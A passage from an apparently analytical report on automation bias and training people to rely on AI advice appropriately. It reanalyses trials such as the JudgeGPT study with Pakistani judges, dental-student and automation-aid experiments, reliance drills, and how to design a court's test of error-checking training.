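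The hour of training covered how the AI worked, its accuracy compared with experienced dentists, and its drawbacks. Students also practised finding the shortest distance between the decay and the pulp on 11 X-rays, with feedback, and had to get at least eight right. This could help them judge a case for themselves, but the exercise did not include finding the AI's mistakes.

Trained students agreed with the AI in 83% of cases and untrained students in 76%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 69% and 68%. Ramezanzade and colleagues treat agreement as the main outcome, partly because students in an earlier study would have done better if they had always agreed with the AI. But the task had only two possible answers, so we can also use their figures to calculate roughly how often students accepted wrong advice.

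Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of its right predictions that students accepted, and w the share of wrong ones they accepted. Then:

Agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × w

Accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

Agreement − accuracy = (1 − p) × (2w − 1)

The AI's accuracy was 0.78. For the trained students, 0.83 − 0.69 = 0.22 × (2w − 1), so w is about 0.82. The table shows this calculation for both groups, along with discrimination (d') and readiness to accept (c).

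| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of training | 83% | 82% | 0.06 | −0.94 |
| Five-minute video | 78% | 68% | 0.31 | −0.63 |

On these figures, the trained students accepted right and wrong predictions almost equally often. The lesson seems to have made them more willing to agree with the AI without helping them see when it was wrong. Learning how the AI compared with experienced dentists may have made them more reluctant to disagree. With only nine students per group and rounded averages, the apparent fall in their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones could be chance. Ramezanzade and colleagues calculate that a larger trial would need at least 31 students per group to detect a difference in agreement. Detecting a difference in how students handle wrong predictions might take more.

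No published trial appears to have randomly assigned radiologists to receive AI training or not, although AI tools are well established in their field. *Radiology AI training and assessment* lists what training radiologists need against automation bias as an open question. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recommends general education about AI and clinical examples of how bias distorts a diagnosis. These recommendations are reasonable, but they need to be tested in an experiment like Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study, with a randomly chosen half of the radiologists receiving the training first.

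## What changed when judges in Pakistan were trained to use an AI assistant?

A trial of AI training in Pakistan's courts included 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary, compared with only 18 students in the dental trial that randomly assigned AI training. One comparison group received the AI tool without the course on how to use it. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash report in their July 2026 working paper, *Courts of Tomorrow*, that judges who took the course used the tool far more, and that districts with more of these judges resolved more cases. They did not test whether the course helped judges tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones.

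Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and had 2.26 million cases pending in 2024. Before the trial, only about a quarter of the judges said they were familiar with an LLM.

### How JudgeGPT works

The researchers built the tool, JudgeGPT, with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges. The chatbot is based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and uses retrieval-augmented generation to draw on 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes. The researchers divided these documents into overlapping passages of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). When a judge asks a question, the system chooses search terms, ranks the passages by how well their words match those terms, and adds the ten best to the question before the model answers. Footnotes in the answer link to the retrieved passages. The model also has hidden instructions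 to cite only the cases it has received.

The model can still misstate a real case, and a search that matches words can miss a precedent that uses different terms. A judge could discover a misstatement by opening the footnote, but could not tell from the footnotes that the search had missed a better precedent. Mehmood and colleagues do not report how often JudgeGPT's answers contained errors.

### Who received the tool and the training

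All the judges had volunteered. One group received JudgeGPT and a course on using it (the targeted course), a second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the control group received only the general course.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Training period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 487 | Yes | Targeted | March–April 2024 |
| Second wave | 492 | Yes | Targeted | September–October 2024 |
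| Third wave | 218 | Yes | Targeted | February–April 2025 |
| Tool with general course | 180 | Yes | General | February–April 2025 |
| Control | 182 | No | General | February–April 2025 |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening sessions on Zoom over three weeks. Ash, one of the researchers who built JudgeGPT, taught the course. Judges learned what the tool does well and where it fails, and practised using it for legal research, summaries and drafting. They also practised checking its answers and citations against the sources to catch hallucinations. The course included five home assignments that required AI, and a final project on using AI in legal work.

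Ash also taught the general course. Its six lectures covered subjects such as legal research tools, machine learning and bias in AI, but did not teach judges how to use JudgeGPT for judicial tasks. However, the researchers told everyone who received JudgeGPT to verify its answers, and showed them examples of good and bad answers. The trial therefore compares more AI training with less, and no group received the tool without guidance.

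Participants in every group could earn a certificate from the academy and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, and the top 1% could win an invitation to a symposium in Zurich. More than 95% of the judges submitted at least one assignment. Judges might put in less effort if a court offered the same course without these rewards.

According to the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers first randomised 979 judges, then held a second lottery in October 2024 for 580 later applicants. The first two waves add up to 979, and the third wave and the two comparison groups add up to 580, so both comparison groups seem to have come from the later applicants. The fairest test of the targeted course therefore compares the third wave with the two comparison groups, which trained at the same time, but most of the published results compare all three waves with those groups.

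### Use of the tool and attitudes to AI

The table shows how the two groups with JudgeGPT differed from the control group. Usage figures come from the tool's records, and the rest come from a survey about three months after the course.

| | Tool and targeted course | Tool and general course |
|---|---|---|
| Logins per judge | +56 | +10 |
| Prompts per judge | +212 | +25 |
| Frequent use of generative AI at work (control group: 55%) | +13 points | +5 points (not significant) |
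| Support for using AI as a judge (scale of 1 to 4) | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Belief that an AI course can improve judges' productivity (scale of 1 to 4) | +0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |

The first two waves had the tool for longer than the comparison group, which may inflate the difference in total use. But when each group had had access for forty weeks, judges from the targeted course had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, while those from the general course had sent fewer than 50. Some of the early prompts were homework, but the gap kept widening long after the three-week course had ended.

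Use still declined over time. In March 2025, 692 of 1,326 registered users logged in at least once, compared with 234 of 1,531 in May 2026. The number of accounts rose by 183 in June 2025, which suggests that the 182 control judges received access after their course ended. The May 2026 total probably includes them, along with a few test accounts and court secretaries.

Support for AI rose equally among judges who took the targeted course and those who took the general course. Both groups had the tool, so access to it probably explains the rise better than the targeted course does. On the other two survey questions, answers changed more in the targeted-course group, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. More than half of the control group already used generative AI frequently at work, presumably through public tools such as ChatGPT, so the trial measured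 what JudgeGPT and its course added where AI was already in use.

The survey results are weaker in the third wave alone. Compared with the control group, the tool and targeted course raised frequent use of AI by 21 percentage points in the first wave but only 8 in the third, and the 8-point increase was not statistically significant. Mehmood and colleagues describe the results as broadly similar across waves and note that smaller groups give less precise estimates. The effect may also have been larger in the first wave because the judges who signed up first were more enthusiastic.

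Response rates also differed between groups. Judging from the paper's comparison of the groups, the survey results include about 73% of judges assigned to the targeted course, compared with 53% of those assigned to the tool and the general course and 58% of the control group. Mehmood and colleagues calculated how far selective non-response could have distorted the results. Even under pessimistic assumptions, all three survey effects of the tool and targeted course stayed above zero, although two came close to it.

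### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

The researchers classified judges' conversations with the tool by task and by the role the judges gave the AI. On average, about 40% of a judge's conversations were open legal questions, 17% were requests to improve text, 15% to write new text, 12% to find legal sources and 8% to help decide a specific case.

Judges who took the targeted course used JudgeGPT relatively more for improving text and summarising documents, and relatively less for open legal questions, than judges who took the general course. The targeted course had recommended the first two uses and warned that open questions were especially likely to produce hallucinations. The change probably also made answers easier to check, because a judge can compare corrected grammar with the original text but may have to do separate research to check an answer about how the law treats a subject.

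This is the trial's best evidence that training changed which tasks judges used AI for, as well as how often they used it. The researchers classified only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's replies, so the analysis cannot show whether the replies were right, whether judges relied on wrong ones, or whether judges became better at finding errors.

In about a fifth of prompts, judges asked the AI to do a substantive part of their work, such as deciding a case or writing the reasoning with little guidance. One judge, for example, asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. Judges asked for information in almost 60% of prompts. In about another fifth, they had already decided the content and wanted the AI to write, edit or format it.

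Mehmood and colleagues do not claim that training reduced this delegation, although some press coverage says it did. They write only that the targeted course seems to have made judges more likely to make a decision themselves and ask the AI to implement it. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes the result in similar terms. Requests to implement a decision can become more common without any fall in delegation, because judges also asked fewer open questions.

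Even if training reduced the share of prompts that delegated a decision, trained judges could still have delegated more decisions than before because they used the tool so much more. If one-fifth of prompts in both groups delegated a decision, a judge from the targeted course would have delegated about 42 times and a judge from the general course about 5 times. The share in the targeted group would have to fall to about 2% for its judges to delegate only 5 times each.

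### More cases resolved

The official yearbooks give the number of cases that each district resolved in a year, but not how many each judge resolved. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated the share of each district's judges who were in the first wave. They then tested whether resolved cases rose more in 2024, relative to 2021–2023, in districts where that share was higher. Their main estimate is:

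Extra cases resolved per year = 9,239 × share of the district's judges in the first wave

In the median district, the share was about 20%, which implies 1,848 extra cases resolved a year, or 6.3% of the 29,201 that the average district resolved. A district at the 25th percentile, where the share was 6.7%, would have resolved about 616 more.

The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out any one region, and it was far larger than the estimates they got by reshuffling the assignments at random. Before 2024, districts with more trained judges and districts with fewer had followed similar trends. In the survey, judges with JudgeGPT did not report longer hours or a heavier workload, so longer hours probably don't explain the extra cases.

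These results cannot show how much the training contributed. Everyone who had JudgeGPT in 2024 also took the targeted course, and the group with the tool and the general course did not start until February 2025. Access alone might have produced all, some or none of the increase. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of access and training with these records, and conclude only that the gains "may depend on targeted training". Most of the gains in use disappear without training, but nobody has measured whether the same is true of resolved cases, so The Decoder goes too far in saying it of the gains in general.

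The comparison between districts is also less random than the assignment of judges. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each. In one, 12 judges apply and 6 get places in the first wave. In the other, 4 apply and 2 get places. The lottery decided which applicants trained first, but the first district has three times as many trained judges mainly because more of its judges applied. Judges in a district where most volunteer for evening classes may also be more willing to adopt other reforms.

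The districts looked similar before the trial on measures such as caseload and vacancies, but those measures do not capture enthusiasm for reform. A stronger analysis would compare districts with the same share of applicants but different shares of lottery winners. This is possible with the first 979 judges, because about half of them had to wait until September 2024.

### Is the estimated increase plausible?

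Mehmood and colleagues convert their estimate into extra cases per judge. In a district with 20 judges, a 20% share is four judges, who together would have to resolve 1,848 extra cases a year. That is 38.5 extra cases a month for each judge, an increase of a third over the 115 a judge would otherwise resolve.

Such a large effect is hard to reconcile with how little judges used the tool. Between March and August 2024, when only the first wave had accounts, users sent about 27 prompts a month each. To explain the effect, each prompt would have had to lead to about 1.4 extra resolved cases. A good template could speed up many similar orders, and the course may have improved judges' work in other ways. But many prompts were general questions about the law, and some were homework.

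The increase looks even larger in small districts. The median district had 13 judges and resolved 11,731 cases a year. If 20% of them were in the first wave, two or three judges would have had to raise the whole district's output by 16%.

Mehmood and colleagues' summary table also contains impossible values. It lists the share of trained judges with a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, but a share cannot be greater than 1. The table gives a standard deviation of 4.89, while the paper reports 0.20 elsewhere. The mistake may be in the table alone. But if the same values went into the main calculation, a few districts with impossible shares could have strongly affected the result.

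The researchers also estimated the effect using the number of trained judges instead of the share, accounting for the total number of judges in the district. The effect was again positive, but this estimate implies that doubling the number of trained judges would add about 15,000 cases a year, roughly eight times what the main estimate implies for a district going from 20% to 40% of judges trained. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, even if its direction is right.

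Ash and Mehmood (2024) first described the trial in a registration also titled *Courts of Tomorrow*, and planned to study its effect on the rate at which judges resolve cases. But the primary outcomes listed in the AEA RCT Registry are use of the tool, the text of judgments and judges' perceptions, and do not include the district totals. Mehmood and colleagues say these records were not available when they registered the trial. This is reasonable, but the result needs confirmation more than it would if the researchers had fixed the method in advance.

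If researchers had records of how many cases each judge resolves, they could compare the three groups that trained at the same time (218, 180 and 182 judges) and estimate the separate effects of training and of access to the tool. District totals for 2025 may not help much, because the group with the tool and the general course averages only about three judges in each of its 62 districts.

### Did the quality of decisions change?

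At a share of 20%, appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by an estimated 0.17 or so from an average of 19.4, but the evidence that they fell at all is weak. One might expect appeals to rise if judges were clearing cases faster by deciding them carelessly.

The appeal rate is also a limited measure of quality. Some losing parties may not be able to afford an appeal or may not notice the judge's mistake. If a judge resolves more cases in November, the count of resolved cases rises immediately, but some of the appeals will appear in the next year's records. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet study how often higher courts reversed the decisions, and they expect that this data may take several years to become available.

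The researchers also compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, picked the better opinion in each pair based on clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It picked the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had the tool and the targeted course, and in 42% for the control group. The difference was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold. For the group with the tool and the general course, the estimate was higher but much less precise, so the results do not show that the targeted course improved opinions more than access to the tool did.

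To check GPT-5-mini's verdicts, two Pakistani lawyers independently assessed 90 pairs of opinions without knowing which opinion in each pair came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with GPT-5-mini 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5-mini therefore predicted a lawyer's preference about as well as another lawyer did. But the lawyers and the model compared only the texts of the opinions, and without the case file they could not tell whether a clear, well-argued opinion misstated a witness's evidence.

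A score of 50% would mean that the later opinions were no better or worse than the earlier ones, so about half of the gap between the groups exists because the control group's opinions seemed to get worse. Nobody has explained this apparent decline, but the choice of opinions may have contributed. According to the registry, the academy was supposed to supply a random sample of judgments from before and after the training. The researchers instead used opinions that judges submitted during the courses, and judges may have chosen ones they were proud of.

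The opinions' length, readability and signs of gender or religious bias did not change significantly. The number of laws and precedents cited fell by about 3 from an average of 7.4, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true change could be a much larger fall or a small rise. Software that detects AI-generated text flagged 15% of the text in the control group's opinions and about 8 percentage points more in the opinions of judges who had taken the targeted course.

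Mehmood and colleagues warn in their ethics appendix that access to AI without the targeted training may lower the quality of opinions. Their published estimate for judges who had access without this training suggests that quality improved, but it is too imprecise to rule out a decline.

John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University in Australia, accepts that the judges handled more cases more quickly but says it is unclear whether the quality of justice improved. None of the trial's measures shows whether a decision was correct, so they cannot resolve this question.

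### The cost estimate

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that every dollar spent on running JudgeGPT saves the courts about $38.50. Ten judges without JudgeGPT resolve 1,150 cases a month. If each judge using it resolves 153.5, eight could do the same work. Two fewer salaries would save $24,646 a year, and JudgeGPT for eight judges would cost $624. The net saving of $24,022, divided by $624, gives 38.5.

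This covers only the cost of running the system, not the cost of building and maintaining JudgeGPT, collecting its documents, supporting its users or teaching the course. When the researchers assumed a cost about three times as high, the return fell to $11.80 per dollar.

The result depends much more on the increase in resolved cases. If JudgeGPT raised a judge's output by 10% instead of a third, the same work would take slightly more than nine judges. The researchers round up to whole judges, so they would get ten and no saving. No court has cut any posts, and Mehmood and colleagues describe the figure as the value of the extra capacity, not as money saved. With so many cases waiting, Pakistan would have good reason to keep all ten judges.

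### Did judges catch the tool's mistakes?

The targeted course taught judges to verify answers, and Pakistan's Supreme Court has told them to check the references JudgeGPT generates. But the researchers did not measure how often judges checked. They also did not deliberately put errors in JudgeGPT's answers, so the trial has no rate of over-reliance or under-reliance for any group.

Judges may have used JudgeGPT more often because they had learned to catch its errors, or because they liked its answers and had stopped checking them. Either would produce more logins, greater support for AI and more resolved cases, so these results do not show which happened. The Pakistani doctors who had learned to evaluate GPT-4o's output still scored 14 points lower when half of its recommendations contained errors, and the JudgeGPT results do not show that judges would do better.

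The difference could be large in practice. Suppose JudgeGPT wrongly summarises a precedent on bail. A judge who opens the footnote spends a few minutes reading the passage and corrects the order, while one who trusts the summary finishes sooner and leaves the error in. The yearbook records one resolved case either way, so if the accused stays in custody and cannot afford to appeal, the trial's data will not show the mistake.

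## Does practice on an AI adviser's mistakes work, and how can training be tested?

Nobody measured whether practice in checking citations helped the JudgeGPT judges catch mistakes, but there is good reason to expect it to. When a tool is usually right, skipping a check nearly always does no harm, so the next check seems less worthwhile. Training that shows users some of the tool's errors, and tells them when they have missed one, should teach them what the errors look like and that checking is worth the time.

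### Operators who met failures in training

Psychologists tested this idea on industrial automation before LLMs existed. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises an experiment, published by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in 2008, in which 24 people supervised a simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault and suggested a repair. Participants could open system readings to check the diagnosis before accepting it. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could fail.

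Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but not always completely. Across both groups, five participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. Because so few did, the experiment is much stronger evidence that practice increases checking than that it stops people from following wrong advice.

The protection also seems specific to the kind of failure people have met. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave half of another 24 students training in which the aid twice failed to raise an alarm. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then gave one wrong diagnosis. At the first missed alarm, 18% of the students with this training failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 80% of those who had only received a warning. But the training made no difference to whether students followed the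 wrong diagnosis, as 74% of all participants did.

An AI assistant that summarises a trial transcript can invent a witness or leave out an important passage. On this evidence, clerks who practise spotting only invented witnesses may get no better at noticing omissions.

By the second missed alarm, only 22% of the students who had received just a warning failed to notice the fault. They had learned nearly as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. The advantage of training is that users meet their first failure where it does no harm.

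In a larger experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested whether the effect lasts through a run of good advice. They told all 88 participants, who were engineering students, that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it. Half then received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, everyone received a wrong one. The table shows how many people followed it.

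| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The overall difference was statistically significant. Everyone had received the warning, so the difference measures the added effect of experiencing a failure after being told about one. Among people who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, trust fell sharply after an early failure and took most of the session to recover. Those who had experienced the failure kept checking throughout, covering 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for those who had not. Yet the two groups followed the final wrong diagnosis about equally often (3 people against 2). These numbers are too small to show whether the protection was fading.

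Checking the readings did not always help. Five of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of the four reported a normal nitrogen flow when it was much lower than normal. A court that recorded only whether clerks opened each cited judgment would miss this kind of error.

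These students were also unusually well prepared to check the aid. They had spent about four hours learning to diagnose the faults by hand, had passed a test, and could check a diagnosis conclusively against the system's readings. The published error rates cover only cases where the aid's diagnosis was wrong, so they don't show whether the early failure also led people to reject correct diagnoses.

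A review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. These experiments are compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people still followed wrong advice after experiencing a failure. A fall from 20.4% to 4.5% would still be valuable in a courtroom.

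### Teaching people where a model fails

A judge using an LLM cannot check an answer by opening two or three readings. It may be more practical to teach judges which kinds of question the model handles badly, so that they know which answers to spend time checking. Researchers call this training onboarding when it happens before people start using a tool.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to produce such lessons automatically. The method starts with records of how people perform alone and when they choose to rely on the AI without any training. For each past case, the right choice was to use the AI if the person's own answer was worse than the AI's, and otherwise to ignore the AI. Software then looks for groups of similar cases where the same choice is usually right and people's existing habits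 make them less accurate. An LLM describes each group in words, and the software refines the description by finding cases that it wrongly includes or leaves out. People learn the resulting rules during onboarding.

One rule for a fatwa office might be to look up every ruling the model attributes to the Maliki school, because GPT-4o got fewer Maliki than Hanafi rulings right in the FiqhQA test.

The results depended on the task. When people looked for traffic lights in noisy images taken from a car, onboarding raised the joint accuracy of person and AI by 5.2% compared with no onboarding. When people answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help, onboarding had no effect, and showing them the system's recommendations about when to use the AI, without onboarding, made results worse. This may be because people can more easily see that an image is dark or blurred than tell which group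 a written question belongs to. Most questions that judges and muftis ask an LLM are written.

In an earlier experiment, the same team asked participants to work out and describe the AI's weak areas themselves. Only half described them accurately. Those who did performed significantly better, although they may have been more able to begin with.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera and colleagues studied short written descriptions of an AI's behaviour. They argue that a description should help users decide whether to rely on the AI and how to correct it when it is wrong, be easy to remember, and cover only the most common or most serious problems. For example, "This tool can make mistakes" is too vague for a clerk to act on. A more useful warning would include both the error and the remedy, such as "This tool often cites repealed sections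 of the tenancy act, so look up each section in the official register."

Before writing such descriptions, a court would have to test the tool on the kind of work the court does. It would have to repeat the test whenever the developer replaced the model, because a clerk who has learned the old model's weaknesses may check the wrong things in the new model's answers.

### When practice on errors made people less accurate

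*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a lesson in which people "debugged" an AI's advice. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. They gave their own answer for each review, saw the AI's verdict and the ten words that had influenced it most, then gave a final answer. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

Between two sets of ten reviews, about three-quarters of the participants took the lesson. For each of eight more reviews, they decided whether the AI was right and corrected any highlighting they thought was misleading. After each one, they learned whether the AI had been right and which corrections they had missed. The other participants judged the eight reviews as usual, without feedback.

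The table shows results for those who took the lesson. The last two rows come from the reliance ratios, RAIR and RSR, and cover only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% |
| Right advice accepted | 38% | 30% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 36% | 39% |

The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but the changes in acceptance were not. Even before the lesson, participants accepted right and wrong advice about equally often when it contradicted them, so they could barely tell the two apart. There was no sign that the lesson improved this ability. Tiredness may explain some of the fall in accuracy, because the session lasted 51 minutes on average.

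The lesson may have failed partly because it made the AI look worse than it was. He and colleagues made the advice wrong in half of the practice cases, compared with a fifth of the test cases. Participants were already underestimating the AI, guessing that it was right in fewer than six cases out of ten. Acceptance of correct advice fell most clearly in the group that saw the AI's worst errors first, from 43% to 29%, although the order of the practice cases made no significant difference overall. He and colleagues warn trainers against giving users a bad first impression of an AI system.

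Feedback also has to teach people something they can use in the next case. A life-support operator who learns that a diagnosis was wrong can go back to the reading that contradicted it and look for the same sign next time, but someone who learns that a hotel review was fake may not know what to look for in the next one. Practice may therefore help clerks more with invented citations, which they can look up, than with weighing testimony.

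### Medical students before and after AI access

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses in a practice case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced them.

Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94, a significant gain overall. The students who had done worst at first improved the most. They had the most room to improve, and some had probably been unlucky the first time.

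Students rated the AI as more influential if their accuracy had changed, whether it had risen or fallen. Those students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Asking people how much an AI tool influenced them is therefore a poor way to find harmful advice.

Everyone attended the lecture, so the exercise cannot show whether the lecture helped. There was also no group that reconsidered the case without AI. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining lessons on AI with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion. The exercise produces good material for such a discussion, because a teacher can show each of the 26 students that they ranked the correct diagnosis higher before consulting the chatbot than after. A trial would still have to test whether this makes students more careful with the next case.

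### How long does the effect last?

The life-support and hotel-review experiments tested people on the same day they encountered the errors. The French pupils who learned to question a chatbot took their test two days later, and the longer records from JudgeGPT cover only how much judges used it. None of these studies shows whether practice on errors still protects people a month later.

The interval matters because a good tool gives people few reminders that it can be wrong. A tool that is right 95% of the time gives an average of 19 correct answers for each wrong one, and in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. If checking eventually declines too, a single course will not be enough, and people will need to see errors again from time to time.

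### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes reliance drills, in which an organisation secretly adds mistakes to an AI tool's advice and sees who catches them. Many companies already do something similar with fake scam emails.

The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to add and assesses the risk. After the drill, it checks for harm and helps anyone who missed the mistake. Hunter and colleagues suggest starting with a simple warning, then giving a course on checking methods, such as checklists, if the problem continues. If many people miss the same mistakes, the organisation may need to change its procedures or stop using the tool.

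An LLM can write the mistakes used for practice. In one example, a patient is short of breath and has a heart sound that points to a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to give a false answer with a convincing explanation, and it answered that the patient had a narrowed heart valve. Such errors are easy to produce, but they may be easier or harder to spot than those the tool makes without being told to. A court could instead collect real errors from its own tool and reuse them for practice.

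Drills may make staff anxious about being tricked, lead them to reject too much good advice, or push them towards AI tools that their employer does not monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend debriefing staff after each drill and monitoring morale. They also outline a randomised trial with at least 150 medical students to find out whether drills reduce over-reliance, but they report no results, so drills are still untested.

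Their main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients, with a mistake added to about one email in a thousand. A doctor who sent 50 such emails a day would see one added mistake about every 20 working days. That may be enough for a reminder, but it would take years to learn much about that doctor's error rate. A hospital with 100 such doctors would collect about five results a day, enough to compare departments or track a trend.

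Courts and fatwa offices would need stricter safeguards than Hunter and colleagues propose.

Hunter and colleagues would allow unannounced drills during normal work if the organisation can stop them before they do harm. For especially dangerous work, such as controlling nuclear weapons, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Courts should follow the stricter rule and not run drills on live cases. If the system for intercepting mistakes failed, an invented precedent could end up in a real order, and the people in the case never agreed to take part. Closed cases and fictitious fatwa requests avoid this risk.

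Trainers should tell participants in advance that the exercise contains some mistakes, and afterwards show them each mistake with the source that disproves it. Otherwise, a clerk might remember a false summary of a real case and use it later. Vicente and Matute found that participants kept making the AI's errors after the AI was switched off.

**Drill results should not be used for discipline.** Hunter and colleagues set no such limit, but if a missed error could damage someone's career, the safest response would be to reject every doubtful draft. The drill would then encourage under-reliance and no longer show how people normally work. Managers should see only group results, and individuals should receive their own scores privately.

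### A worked test for a court or fatwa council

Suppose a court wants to know whether a course on checking AI drafts works. It randomly assigns half of the judges and clerks taking part to take the course before a test and the rest to take it afterwards. In the test, everyone reviews 20 short AI drafts based on closed cases, with access to the usual legal databases. Five drafts contain a planted error, such as an invented citation, a repealed statute or an omitted passage of testimony. The other 15 are sound. Participants approve or reject each draft and name the error in any they reject, so that examiners can tell whether they found the error or guessed.

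At least one error should be of a kind the course did not cover. Given Bahner and colleagues' finding, the court should not assume that skill at catching one kind of error carries over to another.

The number of participants depends on how large an improvement the court wants to be able to detect. Suppose untrained people accept 60% of the wrong drafts and the court hopes that training will reduce this to 40%. At the usual 5% significance level, a study with 80% power would detect such an improvement four times out of five. The standard formula gives:

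Judgements per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The formula assumes that all the judgements are independent, but five from the same clerk are not, because a careful clerk will tend to catch several errors and a hurried one to miss several. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.2, the study needs more of them:

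Increase = 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

People per group = 94 × 1.8 ÷ 5 ≈ 34

The court would therefore need about 68 participants in total. Adding more errors per person would help only modestly, reducing the requirement to 27 people per group with ten errors each and 23 with 20. The correlation is a guess until the court runs a pilot, and at 0.4 the test would need 49 people per group. If training reduced acceptance of wrong drafts only from 60% to 50%, the court would need about 139 people per group to detect the improvement.

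The 15 sound drafts show whether the course has also made people reject good work. Detecting this can require a larger study than detecting a change in how many errors people catch. If acceptance of sound drafts fell from 90% to 80%, the same calculation, with 15 judgements per person, gives about 50 people per group. A study with 34 per group could easily miss the drop.

If the court misses that change, it could adopt a training course that does harm. If 90 out of every 100 of the tool's drafts are sound, the course would help people catch two more of the ten bad drafts but make them reject nine more of the good ones. The court should therefore plan for at least 50 people per group and report both acceptance rates with their margins of error.

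A fatwa council could use the same design with drafts that misattribute hadiths or misreport a law school's position. The test would leave out rulings on which scholars legitimately disagree. A council with a dozen muftis would be too small to run the test alone, so several councils would have to pool their results, each holding its own lottery.

To find out whether the effect lasts, the court or councils could delay the second group's course for three months and retest everyone on new drafts just before it begins. After that course, no untrained group remains for comparison.

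## Can the order and form of advice improve reliance?

Practice on errors takes staff time, and people may need to repeat it. A court or hospital could instead change its AI tool so that users handle the advice better, whether or not they have taken a course. Designers have tried changing when the advice appears and how it is explained, and marking advice that looks doubtful. These changes are the main alternative to training. Like training, they work only if users reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice.

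### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they can accept advice, such as a delay or a requirement to answer first. It should weaken anchoring, because a judge who has already written "release" is less likely to start from the tool's "detain". Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such steps can reduce over-reliance on AI, although they take more effort.

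Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested three versions of this idea. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict immediately for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. The second experiment did the same with a percentage showing how similar the faces were. In the third, people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them.

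None of the three versions made people significantly more accurate overall. People followed the AI's verdict more when they had asked for it, perhaps because they asked mainly when they were unsure. They followed the AI less when they had asked for a similarity rating, and when it contradicted an answer they had already given. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice or showing it selectively can reduce over-reliance, but that people also ignore more correct advice.

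That is a bad tradeoff when the AI is this accurate. Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. In 1,000 pairs, the AI would be right and the person wrong in 185 (1,000 × 0.925 × 0.2), and the person would be right and the AI wrong in 60 (1,000 × 0.075 × 0.8). The person should therefore give way in about three out of four disagreements, but committing to an answer first makes that harder.

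Deciding before seeing the tool's advice makes more sense when the person is at least as accurate as the tool. The judge in Dane County was more accurate than the risk score, so the judge would have risked little by writing down a provisional decision before looking at the score. This would be less useful to a tenant who doesn't know the law, because the tenant's first answer would be a guess.

### Separate assessments by a doctor and an AI

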